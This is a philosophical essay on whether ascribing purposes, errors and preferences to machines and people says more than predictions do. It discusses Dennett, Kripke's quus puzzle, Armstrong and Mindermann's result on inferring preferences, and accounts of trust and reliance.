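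Dennett's answer follows the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who published a theory of *proper functions* in 1984. Roughly, the proper function of a thing is whatever its predecessors did that explains why things of its kind still exist. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the function even of a heart too damaged to do it. A thing's function also doesn't have to be what it usually does. Millikan pointed out that sperm are for fertilising eggs although very few ever do, so the best prediction about any particular sperm is that it will fail.

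On this account, whether the machine is correct to accept its first Panamanian coin depends on how it got to Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it because it would accept quarter-balboas, accepting them is now its function and the first acceptance is correct. If the machine arrived by accident, the first acceptance is neither correct nor mistaken. The machine will acquire the new function once somebody notices how useful it is and keeps it for that reason.

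Dennett allowed whether a response is right or wrong to depend on somebody's choice, even though that choice doesn't change how the machine responds. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction-only view. But he saw it as a practical question of how best to talk about the machine, not as revealing a hidden fact about it.

Many of Dennett's opponents would agree with him about vending machines. Jerry Fodor had told him such cases were irrelevant because machines get their meaning only from us, whereas people have *original intentionality*, meaning that our thoughts are about things in their own right. Dennett compared the machine to a man called Jones, who is used to horses and arrives on a planet of "schmorses", which only a trained biologist with special apparatus could tell from horses. Jones looks at one and thinks what he would ordinarily express by saying "horse". According to Fodor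 and others, either he wrongly believes he sees a horse or he rightly believes he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thought there need be no fact about which of these Jones believes, any more than there need be such a fact about the machine's first coin.

To make this easier to accept, Dennett asked readers to imagine that they wanted to sleep until 2401. You would need a robot to carry your sleeping body, find energy and keep out of danger for four centuries. Since you couldn't wake up to guide it, it would have to make its own plans. The robot makes a mistake when it does something that tends to stop it from protecting you. However clever it becomes, it gets its purposes from you. Dennett took from the biologist Richard Dawkins the idea that we are the same sort of machine, built by natural selection to preserve our genes. He concluded that the meaning of our thoughts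 is borrowed too, and that where the history of our species supports two accounts of what something in us is for, neither is the right one.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to purpose, because you knew what you wanted from the robot, whereas natural selection doesn't want anything. Dennett accepted this and took it as one more reason not to expect a definite answer. It is also hard to see how the history of our species could make thirty-four a wrong answer to seven times five, since our ancestors did not survive by multiplying. The mathematician who says "thirty-four" seems to be wrong because of what she was trying to work out.

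### Adding and quadding

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that someone is trying to add, a puzzle he drew from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the puzzle uses an invented operation called *quus*. If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* equals *x* plus *y*. Otherwise it is 5. So 20 quus 30 is 50, but 68 quus 57 is 5.

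Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her answers so far fit both addition and quus. If the sceptic is right, she should answer "5" to 68 + 57 to go on using the word in the same way. Kripke agreed that the suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact about her ought to make it false, and he could not find one.

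The obvious candidate is that she would have said "125" if anyone had asked her. On the *dispositional view*, what she means by "plus" depends on the answers she is disposed to give. Kripke raised three objections. The first is that she can handle only a limited range of numbers before she dies, and some other operation always matches addition within that range but differs beyond it. Supposing that she had a far bigger brain and a far longer life doesn't help, because nobody knows what she would say then, or whether she would go mad.

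His second objection concerns people who make systematic mistakes. Someone answers "10" to 6 + 5, "11" to 6 + 6 and "12" to 6 + 7. If we have to infer what she means from her answers, then she means some other operation and has got all three right, even though we would like to say that she means addition and keeps getting it wrong. The third objection is that dispositions determine what she will say, whereas what she means is supposed to determine what she *should* say.

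The second objection also applies to machines. Suppose a calculator displays 5 for 57 + 68, and for every other sum in which either number is 57 or more. One technician calls it an adder with a fault that makes it display 5 in just those cases. Another says it computes quus and works perfectly. With the device that got 98 sums right, a technician could choose between hypotheses by repeating old sums or trying new ones. Neither test would help here, because the two technicians expect the same display for every possible sum and disagree only about whether the 5 is an error.

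An engineer might suggest opening the calculator to see which program it runs. Kripke had an argument against this as well, which Buechner (2012), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, presents as a consequence of Kripke's case against the dispositional view. Kripke's target is the idea that a physical machine embodies one particular abstract program, which many people consider the safest part of the computer model of the mind. As Feser (2012) summarises the argument in *kripke contra computationalism*, gears stick and components melt in any real machine, so when we say which program it is running, we are describing what it would do if nothing went wrong. But what counts as going wrong depends on the program, and there is always some eccentric program under which a stuck gear is working correctly and a freely turning one would be malfunctioning. We therefore can't identify the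 program by asking what the machine would do without malfunctions, because we would already need to know the program to tell which events were malfunctions.

Several readers replied under Feser's post that anyone who understands the circuits can see what the machine is doing. An engineer can work out what it will display, but the two technicians already agree about that. She may find a broken connection and call it the fault, but another reader pointed out that a fuse is designed to break a connection. He also mentioned that his pocket calculator shows "Error" when the numbers get too big. It may be an adder that fails on large numbers, or it may be working as it should.

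Even the smallest parts of a circuit can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, a component might output a high voltage only when both its input voltages are high. It computes "and" if a high voltage stands for 1, and "or" if a high voltage stands for 0.

This is why Kripke thought that an appeal to competence could not answer the sceptic. Someone who says that the calculator has the competence to add, and that the 5 is an error of performance, has assumed that addition is the standard, when the technicians were asking which standard applies. Saying that the calculator would give the sum if it were working "properly" makes the same assumption. Kripke remarked in a footnote that if Wittgenstein was right, Chomsky's notion of competence would have to be understood very differently from how linguists usually treat it.

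The distinction between competence and performance is still useful despite his argument. Once we know from the manual that the calculator is meant to add, we can use the distinction to separate its random slips from the sums it can't do, as the technician did with the earlier device. But we can't infer the standard from the calculator's answers by first setting aside the wrong ones.

Kripke rejected the sceptic's conclusion that nobody ever adds, calling it "insane and intolerable", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). The solution he found in Wittgenstein is that we may say someone means addition if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. A mistake is then, roughly, an answer that other speakers would reject. This account would suit the prediction-only view, since we can predict what people will reject, but it faces the old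 objection that all the speakers in a community can make the same mistake.

The puzzle also doesn't depend on a strong notion of obligation. Many commentators have taken Kripke to hold that if we mean something by a word, we are obliged to use it in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* report that at a seminar in 2021 he said he had meant only something hypothetical, presumably that you should say "125" *if* you want to keep to what you meant. The two technicians need no stronger "ought" than this, and neither has to think the calculator is under an obligation.

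### Tea, coffee and a minus sign

The same problem arises for desires, and there is a mathematical result about it from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs infer what people want from what they do. Most methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips, but people also err systematically. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what a program could learn about someone's preferences without knowing in advance how rational that person was.

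Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two components. The *reward function*, *R*, assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants to do it. The *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all her good sense, biases and mistakes. Her *policy*, π, is what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already has the whole of π, so watching her longer would add no information.

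Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any behaviour and any set of desires, some planner connects the two, such as one that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

Suppose Nadia picks tea over coffee every morning. We might set *R*(tea) = 1 and *R*(coffee) = 0, and say that she takes the drink with the higher value. If we reverse the signs, tea is worth −1 and coffee is worth 0. She now wants coffee, but she will still end up with tea if she always takes the drink with the *lower* value. We can define the reverse of any planner *p* by the equation (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The two minus signs then cancel, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Someone who maximises *R* and someone who minimises −*R* will therefore act alike in every situation.

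| Ascription | What Nadia wants | How she chooses | Which cups of tea are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of *R* | Tea | Takes what she wants most | None |
| Minimiser of −*R* | Coffee | Takes what she wants least | All of them |
| Indifferent | Neither | Takes tea whatever she wants | None |

Asking her doesn't help. If she says she loves tea, or smiles at a cup of it, that is more behaviour, and the second ascription fits it too if we suppose that she also chooses the words and expressions that least suit her desires.

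Simplicity gives us little reason to prefer the first ascription to the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an ascription by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. A programmer can turn the first ascription into the second by adding two minus signs, so the shortest programs for the two are almost the same length.

The indifferent Nadia does even better by this measure. Combining a compatible planner and reward function gives her behaviour, so no ascription can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The indifferent ascription is hardly any longer than that description, since it adds only that she does these things whatever she wants.

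A realistic account of a person probably has to be longer, because it must specify her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of someone's planner would have to include such effects and their sizes. So a preference for simpler accounts may count against the true one.

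Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the reversed and indifferent ascriptions are about as simple as any, provided that the programming language is reasonable. (Someone could invent a language in which the right ascription was a single symbol, but they would need to know which one was right.) Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic ascriptions are more complex, although they give several reasons for it.

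*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same paper, contrasts this with science. If two theories will always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which is true. But someone who wants to please Nadia has to know whether to bring her tea or coffee. If he always brings tea and she wants coffee, he does as badly as he can. If he tosses a coin, he will be wrong half the time whichever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst loss possible.

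A defender of the prediction-only view can answer that the first two ascriptions differ only in notation. Someone who says that Nadia "wants" coffee and always takes what she wants least is using "wants" for what everyone else calls "dislikes". Once we translate the word, the disagreement disappears, and everyone agrees on bringing her tea. This is a good reply when someone has reversed all the desires and the rule for choosing together.

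Translating one ascription into the other works less well when they differ over only some of a person's choices. Suppose Nadia drinks tea at home and coffee at the office. One friend says she prefers tea everywhere but drinks coffee at work out of habit. Another says she prefers tea at home and coffee at work. They agree about what she would do if her colleagues were away, if the coffee ran out or if somebody offered her a choice, and they use "prefers" in the same way when they talk about what she drinks at home. To translate one friend's opinion into the other's, we would have to say that "prefers" changes its meaning when they talk about the office. It is more natural to say that they disagree about whether her office coffee is a lapse.

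### Interpretations with no mistakes in them

Armstrong and Mindermann let the interpreter ascribe any degree of irrationality to Nadia. The model of McGregor and colleagues instead permits only ascriptions that make the system's behaviour the best possible. Every system still has at least one such ascription, because we can always suppose that it believes it will succeed whatever it does, which makes all behaviour equally good.

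We can't predict what the system will do from an ascription like that. We need one that makes the system's behaviour *uniquely* best, and only deterministic systems have such ascriptions. A system that turns left or right at random is a mixture of one that always turns left and one that always turns right. If one of these does better than the other, the mixture is not best, and if they do equally well, the mixture is only tied for best.

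A permissible ascription always makes the behaviour optimal, so under it the system can fail through bad luck or false belief but never by choosing badly. When the drinks machine accepts a slug, we can say that it wants a quarter and mistakes the slug for one, or that it wants any disc of a quarter's size and weight, in which case nothing has gone wrong.

The ascriptions can also differ over which beliefs are false. Suppose a stranded sailor fires a flare that has a 90 per cent chance of alerting the coastguard, and he can't tell whether it has. His only goal is to alert them at least once, so his next step matters only if they missed the flare, and he should plan for that case. One observer says the sailor thinks help is probably coming but is planning in case it isn't. Another says he is certain that nobody saw the flare. The same next steps are best on either ascription. If the coastguard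 is already on its way, only the second observer has ascribed a false belief to him.

McGregor and colleagues prove a general version of this. After each step, we may ascribe to the system the beliefs it would have if it had learned that it had not yet succeeded, even if it has no way of learning this and has already succeeded. They also show how to build another ascription, in which the system takes account only of what it has done and sensed.

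McGregor and colleagues' model allows for limited systems by comparing a system only with others of a certain class, such as those without memory. The same behaviour may be the best a system could do without memory but worse than it could have done with memory, so whether it falls short depends on which class we choose. They add that the model cannot distinguish believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. They suspect that explaining the pattern of a system's delays and errors would require an account of how it processes information.

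*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) considers a machine's internal states as well as its behaviour. A POMDP is a mathematical description of a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters. An interpreter assigns a belief to each of the machine's internal states. When an input moves the machine into a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that someone with the old belief should reach on receiving the input, according to the laws of probability. The machine's outputs must also be the best ones for its supposed goal. These requirements rule out some interpretations that would fit the behaviour alone, and they give some support to Block's view that inner processing matters.

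Biehl and Virgo's approach does not help with the machine in Panama. It requires a machine's beliefs to be consistent with one another over time, but not correct. Shipping the drinks machine abroad changes none of its internal states, so the same interpretations are available before and after the move. Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with a recent method for discovering agents, which also uses information about how a system was created, as Millikan's theory does.

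### What the owner will repair

Someone who holds the prediction-only view could object that these examples leave out the people around the machine. If the drinks machine is there to detect quarter-balboas, its owner will call an engineer when it starts refusing them, but he won't mind if it refuses US quarters. When he replaces it, he will look for a model that accepts quarter-balboas and rejects US quarters. If the calculator is a faulty adder, its owner is likely to take it back to the shop. So ascriptions that lead to the same predictions about what the machine will do may still lead to different predictions about what people will do to it.

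This is true, and it is often how we find out what an unfamiliar device is for. But people do not repair every error. Dennett remarked that owners sensibly put up with a few slugs, since a better coin tester would cost more than it saved. We can predict with confidence that they will leave the tester alone, even though it still makes an error whenever it accepts a slug. An owner who has misread the instructions may also call out an engineer to mend a machine that is working perfectly. And a machine that nobody ever services again can still wrongly accept a slug.

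It doesn't help to ask instead what the owner *would* change if he understood the machine completely and repairs cost nothing. He might want it to play music or attract more customers, and its failure to do these things is not an error. We would have to count only the changes he would make to get the machine to do its job properly, but then we would already need to know its job, which is what we were trying to discover. Kripke found the same circularity in the appeal to ideal conditions.

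It seems better to say that the machine is for detecting quarter-balboas because that is what the owner wants it to do. But then the standard for the machine depends on a desire we ascribe to the owner, and we can apply the minus signs to him too. Suppose he wants his machine to fill up with slugs, but perversely always does whatever makes this least likely. All his calls to the engineer fit this account. Nobody would believe it, but its predictions are as good as those of the sensible account, so poor prediction can't be the reason to reject it.

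### Ways of breaking the tie

The maker's specification can set the standard for what counts as an error in a calculator, as it can for Intel's Pentium. If the maker specified addition, the device is a faulty adder. Feser observes that we go outside the machine when we consult the programmer. That is no reason to doubt that the calculator is faulty, since many facts about a thing depend on something outside it. For example, a banknote is genuine because of who printed it, even though a perfect forgery could be physically identical.

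The objection is stronger against explaining human thought in this way, because nobody wrote a specification for us. Even for a calculator, someone has to understand the specification. Suppose it explains addition by telling you to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. Kripke's sceptic will suggest that by "count" the writer meant *quount*, which agrees with counting as long as the heaps are small. The calculator's standard of correctness comes from what its makers meant, and the specification doesn't settle what that was.

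An appeal to history, like Millikan's, needs no author, and it explains how a diseased heart can fail at something it has never done. But natural selection depends on what our ancestors actually did, so it favours two dispositions equally if they led to the same actions in every situation our ancestors met. As Buechner points out, any program evolution might have given us has a rival that would have had the same survival value.

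Dennett accepted that there is sometimes no answer to whether someone has made a mistake. In his example, a tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas that they sometimes come across in their marshes, and which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a different gas of the same chemical family, and they call that "glug" too. Whether they are wrong depends on whether the word means methane or any gas of the family. Dennett thought that question had no answer until somebody taught them some chemistry.

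That is plausible for "glug" but much less so for an accountant who writes 5 as the sum of 68 and 57. She has made a mistake whether or not any of her ancestors or teachers ever did that sum. If her history fit addition and quaddition equally well, most people would conclude that something other than history settled which one she was computing.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose breaking the tie with *normative assumptions*, assumptions about which desires people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that we judge one another's preferences and irrationality all the time, and often agree. Behaviour and simplicity alone could not have led us to these judgements, so they infer that we share some assumptions we did not learn from observation. They compare this to David Hume's claim that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is". In both cases the conclusion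 needs a premise that the observations don't provide, though the comparison is a little loose because Nadia's wanting tea seems to be a plain fact about her.

A common assumption is that people choose an option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so they choose better options more often. Under this assumption, if Nadia takes tea on nine mornings out of ten, the odds are nine to one and tea must be worth more to her than coffee by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, which rules out the possibility that she prefers coffee.

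This assumption can be wrong about people who regularly make the same mistake. By the same calculation, a man with toothache who puts off calling the dentist on nine days out of ten must prefer not to call, even if he is in pain and despises himself for it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated bad choices make the method less accurate. A better assumption would allow for procrastination and other weaknesses, but people do not entirely agree about what these are. One study Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So an interpreter who separates someone's desires from her mistakes relies partly on opinions that come from the interpreter's own upbringing.

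We can use a specification, a history of selection or an assumption about what is reasonable to decide which responses are errors, but none of them changes what we should expect the system to do next. A defender of the prediction-only view can therefore reject all three. He can stop calling the drinks machine a detector and say only that it accepts discs about 24 millimetres across that weigh about 5.7 grams. This description is true in both countries and predicts the machine's behaviour as well as either of the others, but he couldn't use it to judge whether the machine does its job well.

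## What an ascription permits: reliance and trust

Describing the drinks machine only as something that accepts discs of a certain size and weight would not help its customers much. Suppose a woman in Panama puts in a quarter-balboa and the machine returns it. She can complain that it should have taken the coin only if the machine is meant to accept quarter-balboas. Telling her that it is gives her grounds for complaint, even if she could already predict how it would treat every coin in her purse. Some philosophers have looked for the meaning of ascriptions in what they allow people to infer, expect or demand.

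### Inference tickets

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that some ascriptions, such as calling a window brittle, give us an *inference ticket* rather than report something going on in the glass. The ticket allows us to infer one fact from another, for example "the window broke" from "a stone hit the window". We can also use it to predict what will happen if children play football nearby, work out from the broken glass that something hit the window, or keep the window whole by closing the shutters.

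Ryle treated skills in much the same way, although ascribing a skill permits a wider range of inferences. A man who hits the bull's-eye once may have been lucky. If he is a good shot, he will probably get close again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and if he misses, his next few shots will get nearer. He can also advise the person beside him on how much to allow for the wind.

Someone who holds the prediction-only view can accept all of this, because Ryle's licence is mainly a licence to predict. His critics thought he had left out whatever it is in the glass that makes the inferences good. Ryle could reply that people knew which things were brittle long before anyone knew about molecules, but those people presumably assumed that something about glass explained why it kept breaking.

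The marksman's ticket lets us infer some facts about him from others. Ascribing competence to a doctor can also let us infer facts about her patients. If she is good at diagnosing measles and says that Leo has it, we can conclude that he does.

### Taking someone's word

Robert Brandom based his account of reliability on this kind of inference. In his view, calling the doctor reliable about measles means endorsing the inference from "she says it is measles" to "it is measles". You can endorse it without supposing that she could justify her diagnosis. Brandom discussed workers who sort newly hatched chicks by sex and are nearly always right, although they can't say how they do it.

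He explained knowledge along the same lines. If you say that the doctor *knows* that Leo has measles, you attribute a belief to her, accept that she is entitled to it, and commit yourself to it too. This is why "she knows he has measles, but he hasn't" is a contradiction, while "she believes he has measles, but he hasn't" is not.

Someone who ascribes competence therefore takes on a commitment too. Suppose the manager of a clinic tells parents that the doctor is reliable about measles. She then diagnoses Leo with measles, but the manager says he has no idea whether Leo has it. The parents can accuse him of inconsistency. A statistician who had said only that tests confirmed 95 of her last 100 diagnoses could more easily decline to give an opinion. But if he had also predicted that 95 per cent of her future diagnoses would be right, he would have no more excuse than the manager for declining.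 So the manager may just be committed in the way anyone who makes a prediction is.

Brandom doubted that a success rate alone could settle how reliable a person is, because one person can have several. He adapted an example made famous by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a driver looks at a real barn in a county full of painted barn fronts that she can't tell from real ones. Suppose only 10 of the county's 1,000 apparent barns are real, while each of the state's other 99 counties has 1,000 barns, all of them real. If she says "barn" every time, she will be right 1 per cent of the time in this county and 99 per cent of the time in the state as a whole. Brandom thought that the facts determine both figures but don't determine which one is her reliability, because that depends on which inferences we are prepared to endorse.

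A forecaster can answer that we should use the figure for wherever she will be. A passenger spending the afternoon in this county should expect her to be wrong, while one about to cross the whole state should expect her to be right. On this account, "reliable" is incomplete in the way that "tall" is, since a tall child may be shorter than a short adult. Once we specify "reliable about barns in this county", we are just making an ordinary prediction. This seems a good answer to the problem of the barns, but it does not explain why people would want a word for reliability.

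In *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, Craig (1990) asked what people need the concept of knowledge for. He imagined a simple community whose members depend on one another for information. Someone up a tree, for example, can see whether a dangerous animal is coming when people on the ground can't. They need to pick out a *good informant*, a person who is likely to be right about the question, is willing to answer it and has some feature by which they can recognise her. Craig suggested that the concept of knowledge developed from this need. Because people also recommend informants to one another, and a friend may have more at stake than you do, the standard rises beyond what any one person needs at the moment.

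Craig distinguished informants from mere sources of information. You can learn a tree's age by counting its rings, but the tree is not informing you of anything. People can be mere sources too. If your guest arrives in a wet coat, you can work out that it is raining before she says anything.

MacBain (2004) thinks that the good informant is central to Craig's method and perhaps the most problematic part of it. One possible problem is that a burglar knows where he buried the silver but makes a very bad informant. Craig could reply that the concept of knowledge now extends beyond the need that produced it, but then we can't work out from that need alone exactly what the concept covers. In *On Saying that Someone Knows*, Kappel discusses how to make sense of two questions that Craig's approach raises: what the concept of knowledge is for, and why we attribute knowledge to people. One could answer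 both without saying what "knows" means.

### Two mushroom experts

Suppose Ana and Bruno give advice at a mushroom fair. Half the mushrooms people bring them are edible and half are poisonous, and the only question anyone asks is "Is this edible?" Ana is right 95 per cent of the time and Bruno is wrong 95 per cent of the time. Each is as accurate about edible mushrooms as about poisonous ones.

Whether Ana calls a mushroom edible or poisonous, there is a 95 per cent chance that she is right, while Bruno has a 95 per cent chance of being wrong. You can therefore choose mushrooms as safely with his advice as with hers if you eat only the ones he calls poisonous. In information theory, if a mushroom is equally likely to be edible or poisonous, learning which it is gives you one bit of information. After either expert has spoken, your remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05,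 or about 0.29 bits, so each of them has given you about 0.71 bits. An expert who was right 80 per cent of the time would give you only about 0.28 bits.

Bruno is also a good person to ask for a second opinion. If their errors are independent and he disagrees with Ana, the odds that she is right rise from 19:1 to 361:1 (19 × 19). If he agrees with her, his answer cancels hers, and the odds return to what they were before either of them answered.

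Still, people would call the 80 per cent expert fairly competent and Bruno not competent at all. Part of the explanation is that they would make different predictions about what else Bruno can do:

- His record helps only with yes-or-no questions. If you ask him which of twenty equally likely species a mushroom belongs to, and he is again wrong 95 per cent of the time, he is doing no better than someone who draws names from a hat.
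- He probably eats the mushrooms that he thinks are edible, so he will often be ill.
- His errors may not last. Ana has no reason to change her answers if she learns her record, but Bruno will start to correct himself if he learns his, and anyone who goes on reversing his advice will be poisoned.

But we can remove these differences by having Ana and Bruno sit in booths where they answer only this one question, never eat mushrooms and never find out how they have done. Bruno still gets the answers wrong. You can believe Ana on her word, accepting what she says because she says it. You have to accept the opposite of what Bruno says, as you might with a barometer whose dial is back to front. In Craig's terms, Bruno is a good source of information but a bad informant, because his customers have to correct his answers themselves.

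Whether a person is like Ana or Bruno can depend on how we interpret him. Bulgarians traditionally nod for "no" and shake their heads for "yes". Suppose a traveller in Sofia asks a stallholder whether each of his mushrooms is edible, and the stallholder answers only by nodding or shaking his head. He nods at 95 per cent of the poisonous mushrooms and shakes his head at 95 per cent of the edible ones. He is an excellent judge of mushrooms if he follows the local custom, but a terrible one if he picked up the opposite custom while working abroad.

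The traveller expects the same movements on either interpretation, and he buys whatever the stallholder shakes his head at. One evening a mushroom he bought this way makes him ill. If the stallholder follows the local custom, he told the traveller that the mushroom was safe, and the traveller has reason to complain. If the stallholder follows the foreign custom, he warned the traveller not to eat it, and this warning, unlike his earlier ones, was correct.

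### Kant's neighbours

People often rely on someone who has told them nothing. According to a well-known story, Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours used it as a clock. Baier writes in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that if Kant slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed their trust. They relied on his regular habits, as they could have relied on a church bell.

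For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. You leave something you care about where they could harm it, confident that they won't. Suppose somebody has been poisoning food in the local shop. You may still have to buy food there, and you may rely on the new security guards to scare off the poisoner, but you don't trust the other customers as you used to. You can rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he wants to protect his profits, and you can also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

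Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another *with* something. The trusted person usually has some, but not unlimited, freedom to decide how to look after it. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it has gone beyond what the parents trusted him to do, even if he meant well.

Baier, in *Trust*, a later series of lectures, holds that trust contains a belief, usually unspoken, in the other person's goodwill and competence. Competence matters because goodwill does not ensure success. Parents who are sure that the babysitter loves their child may still not trust him to give her insulin.

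The philosopher Richard Holton objected in 1994 that a confidence trickster also relies on his victim's goodwill, without trusting him. On Holton's account, trusting someone to do something means relying on her to do it and being ready to feel betrayed if she doesn't, and perhaps grateful if she does. In his example, a climber can take hold of either a rope or her companion's hand, and thinks them equally reliable. She predicts that either will take her weight, but she may have a reason to choose the hand, because trusting her companion will bring them closer.

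Readiness to feel betrayed seems neither to guarantee trust nor to be necessary for it. Someone who stopped trusting their spouse years ago may still feel betrayed when the spouse has an affair. Parents may trust their teenage son with the car while half expecting him to misuse it, because they hope their trust will make him more responsible. They may not feel betrayed when he comes home late. Holton's account also has no criterion for when the feeling is justified. Even if Kant's neighbours felt betrayed whenever he overslept, he would not have wronged them.

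The philosopher Katherine Hawley's account explains why not. In 2014 she proposed that you trust someone to do something when you think she is committed to doing it and you count on her to keep that commitment. Her example is a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work. You may plan to eat the leftovers, but if he finishes them himself one day, he has not let you down, because he never committed to feeding you. The commitment need not be an explicit promise, since it can come with a job or a friendship. Kant had no commitment to his neighbours, but he would have had one if he had agreed to act as their clock.

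Hawley thought that a theory of trust should also explain distrust, which is more than not relying on someone. You neither trust nor distrust a shelf to hold your books or a colleague to provide lunch. To distrust your colleague, you must think he has a commitment to do so and expect him not to meet it.

On Hawley's account, competence matters to trust because people need it to keep their commitments. Someone who sincerely promises to mend your boiler but knows nothing about boilers will probably fail, so you shouldn't trust them with the job. Hawley later argued that trustworthy people avoid making commitments they won't be able to fulfil. They need to know the limits of their competence and refuse some requests, even if this disappoints people.

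Trusting someone may not require relying on her. On Kelsall's account, if you trust someone, you believe that she would keep her commitment if you relied on her. You can trust a friend to look after your children without ever asking her to. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* also notes that reliance, unlike trust, responds to practical reasons. A climber may rely on a frayed rope because she has no other, but having no other rope gives her no reason to trust the person who packed it.

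On Kelsall's account, trusting someone to do something involves predicting that she will do it and believing that she has a commitment to do it. Describing her as competent supports the prediction but does not establish that she has the commitment. Kant's competence as a walker, for example, did not give his neighbours a claim on him.

### Treating something as a person

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson used the term *reactive attitudes* for responses such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. They are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference people show one another. Someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will normally resent only the second person. Strawson contrasted these attitudes with an *objective* attitude, which treats a person as something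 to manage, cure or avoid. If you take an objective attitude to someone, you can fight or negotiate with him, but you can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Dennett argued that one can take the intentional stance towards a thing without admitting it to the moral community. He thought that Strawson and the neuroscientist Donald MacKay had confused these two choices. A hunter can treat a tiger as rational, predicting what it will do by thinking what he would do if someone were hunting him, without giving it any moral standing. It would not be monstrous to dismantle the computer that you play chess with, or even a robot with which you have long conversations. To treat something as a member of the moral community is to take what Dennett called the *personal stance*, which presupposes the intentional stance and adds a moral commitment.

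Emotion does not mark the difference. Dennett observed that a chess player can be coldly rational about her opponent, and a motorist may look after his car with great tenderness. A gardener's concern for his flowers is not a moral commitment, because he does not treat them as rational agents.

Dennett thinks nobody can prove the moral choice to take the personal stance right or wrong, any more than the choice to take the intentional stance. But taking the intentional stance towards a rock gives you useless predictions, whereas you may still predict your neighbour perfectly while refusing to take the personal stance towards him. *Conditions of Personhood* discusses a theme common to several philosophers, including Strawson, that treating something as a person is partly what makes it one. It also discusses the theme that the thing must be able to reciprocate.

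Dennett's 1973 essay also explains why it would be pointless to take the personal stance towards just anything. We hold people responsible when they act on information and reasons, but not when something bypasses their reason. If you creep up behind a man and yell "flinch, please!" in his ear, he will flinch, but he will not be obeying you.

Dennett tested this idea with the case of Tom, an only child who has had a false belief implanted that he has an older brother in Cleveland. In one version, a stranger asks for the brother's name, and Tom realises he can't think of one and gives up the belief. If he does something rash before that happens, we can blame him for not stopping to think. In another version, he insists both that he is an only child and that he has a brother. We do not hold him responsible, because arguments no longer affect him. In a third, he has a set of false memories that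 support one another, and we should excuse him only if a reasonable man taking normal care would not have discovered the fraud.

Dennett was arguing against philosophers who thought that a complete physical explanation of our movements would rule out responsibility. One of them, Malcolm, described a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism opens the door. Once we learn that turning the knob had no effect, we can't say that he opened the door. Malcolm feared that an account of the brain which explained every movement without mentioning intentions would similarly mean that we never act. Dennett replied that a calculator may still be giving the correct answer even if its circuits and the keys someone pressed mean that it has to display 108.

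We can predict whether Tom would respond to an argument, along with much of what else we need to know before we blame him, but deciding whether to blame him is a further step. On Dennett's account, therefore, taking the intentional stance toward someone does not by itself permit us to resent or trust them.

### From licence to content

One can use these cases to argue against the prediction-only view:

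1. Two ascriptions can be predictively equivalent.
2. They can nevertheless license different reliance, complaints or trust.
3. What an ascription licenses is part of its content.
4. So the content of an ascription can go beyond the predictions it supports.

An opponent may attack the first premise by denying that the two interpretations of the Bulgarian stallholder are equivalent. The traveller could point to his own hat, ask "Is this a hat?" and see whether the man nods. Facts that affect what we may demand of people also tend to affect how they behave. If Kant had promised to act as a clock, he would probably apologise for oversleeping. The opponent may suspect that we will always find some difference in behaviour if we look hard enough.

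The calculator that displays 5 for large sums is a counterexample, since the two technicians agree about what it will display for every sum anyone could enter. Its owner has a reason to return it if it is a faulty adder, but not if it is a sound device for computing quus. One pair like the technicians is enough for the first premise, but a pair that differs over trust is much harder to find. Suppose two people agreed about everything Kant would do, say and feel, including how he would respond to a neighbour's reproach. If one of them said he lacked goodwill, they would have very little left to disagree about.

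The second premise is too strong. Reliance depends on expected behaviour, so two ascriptions that predict the same behaviour must support the same reliance. The traveller eats the same mushrooms whichever custom he thinks the stallholder follows, and the calculator's owner will avoid using it for large sums whatever she calls it. But complaints can still differ, which is enough for the argument.

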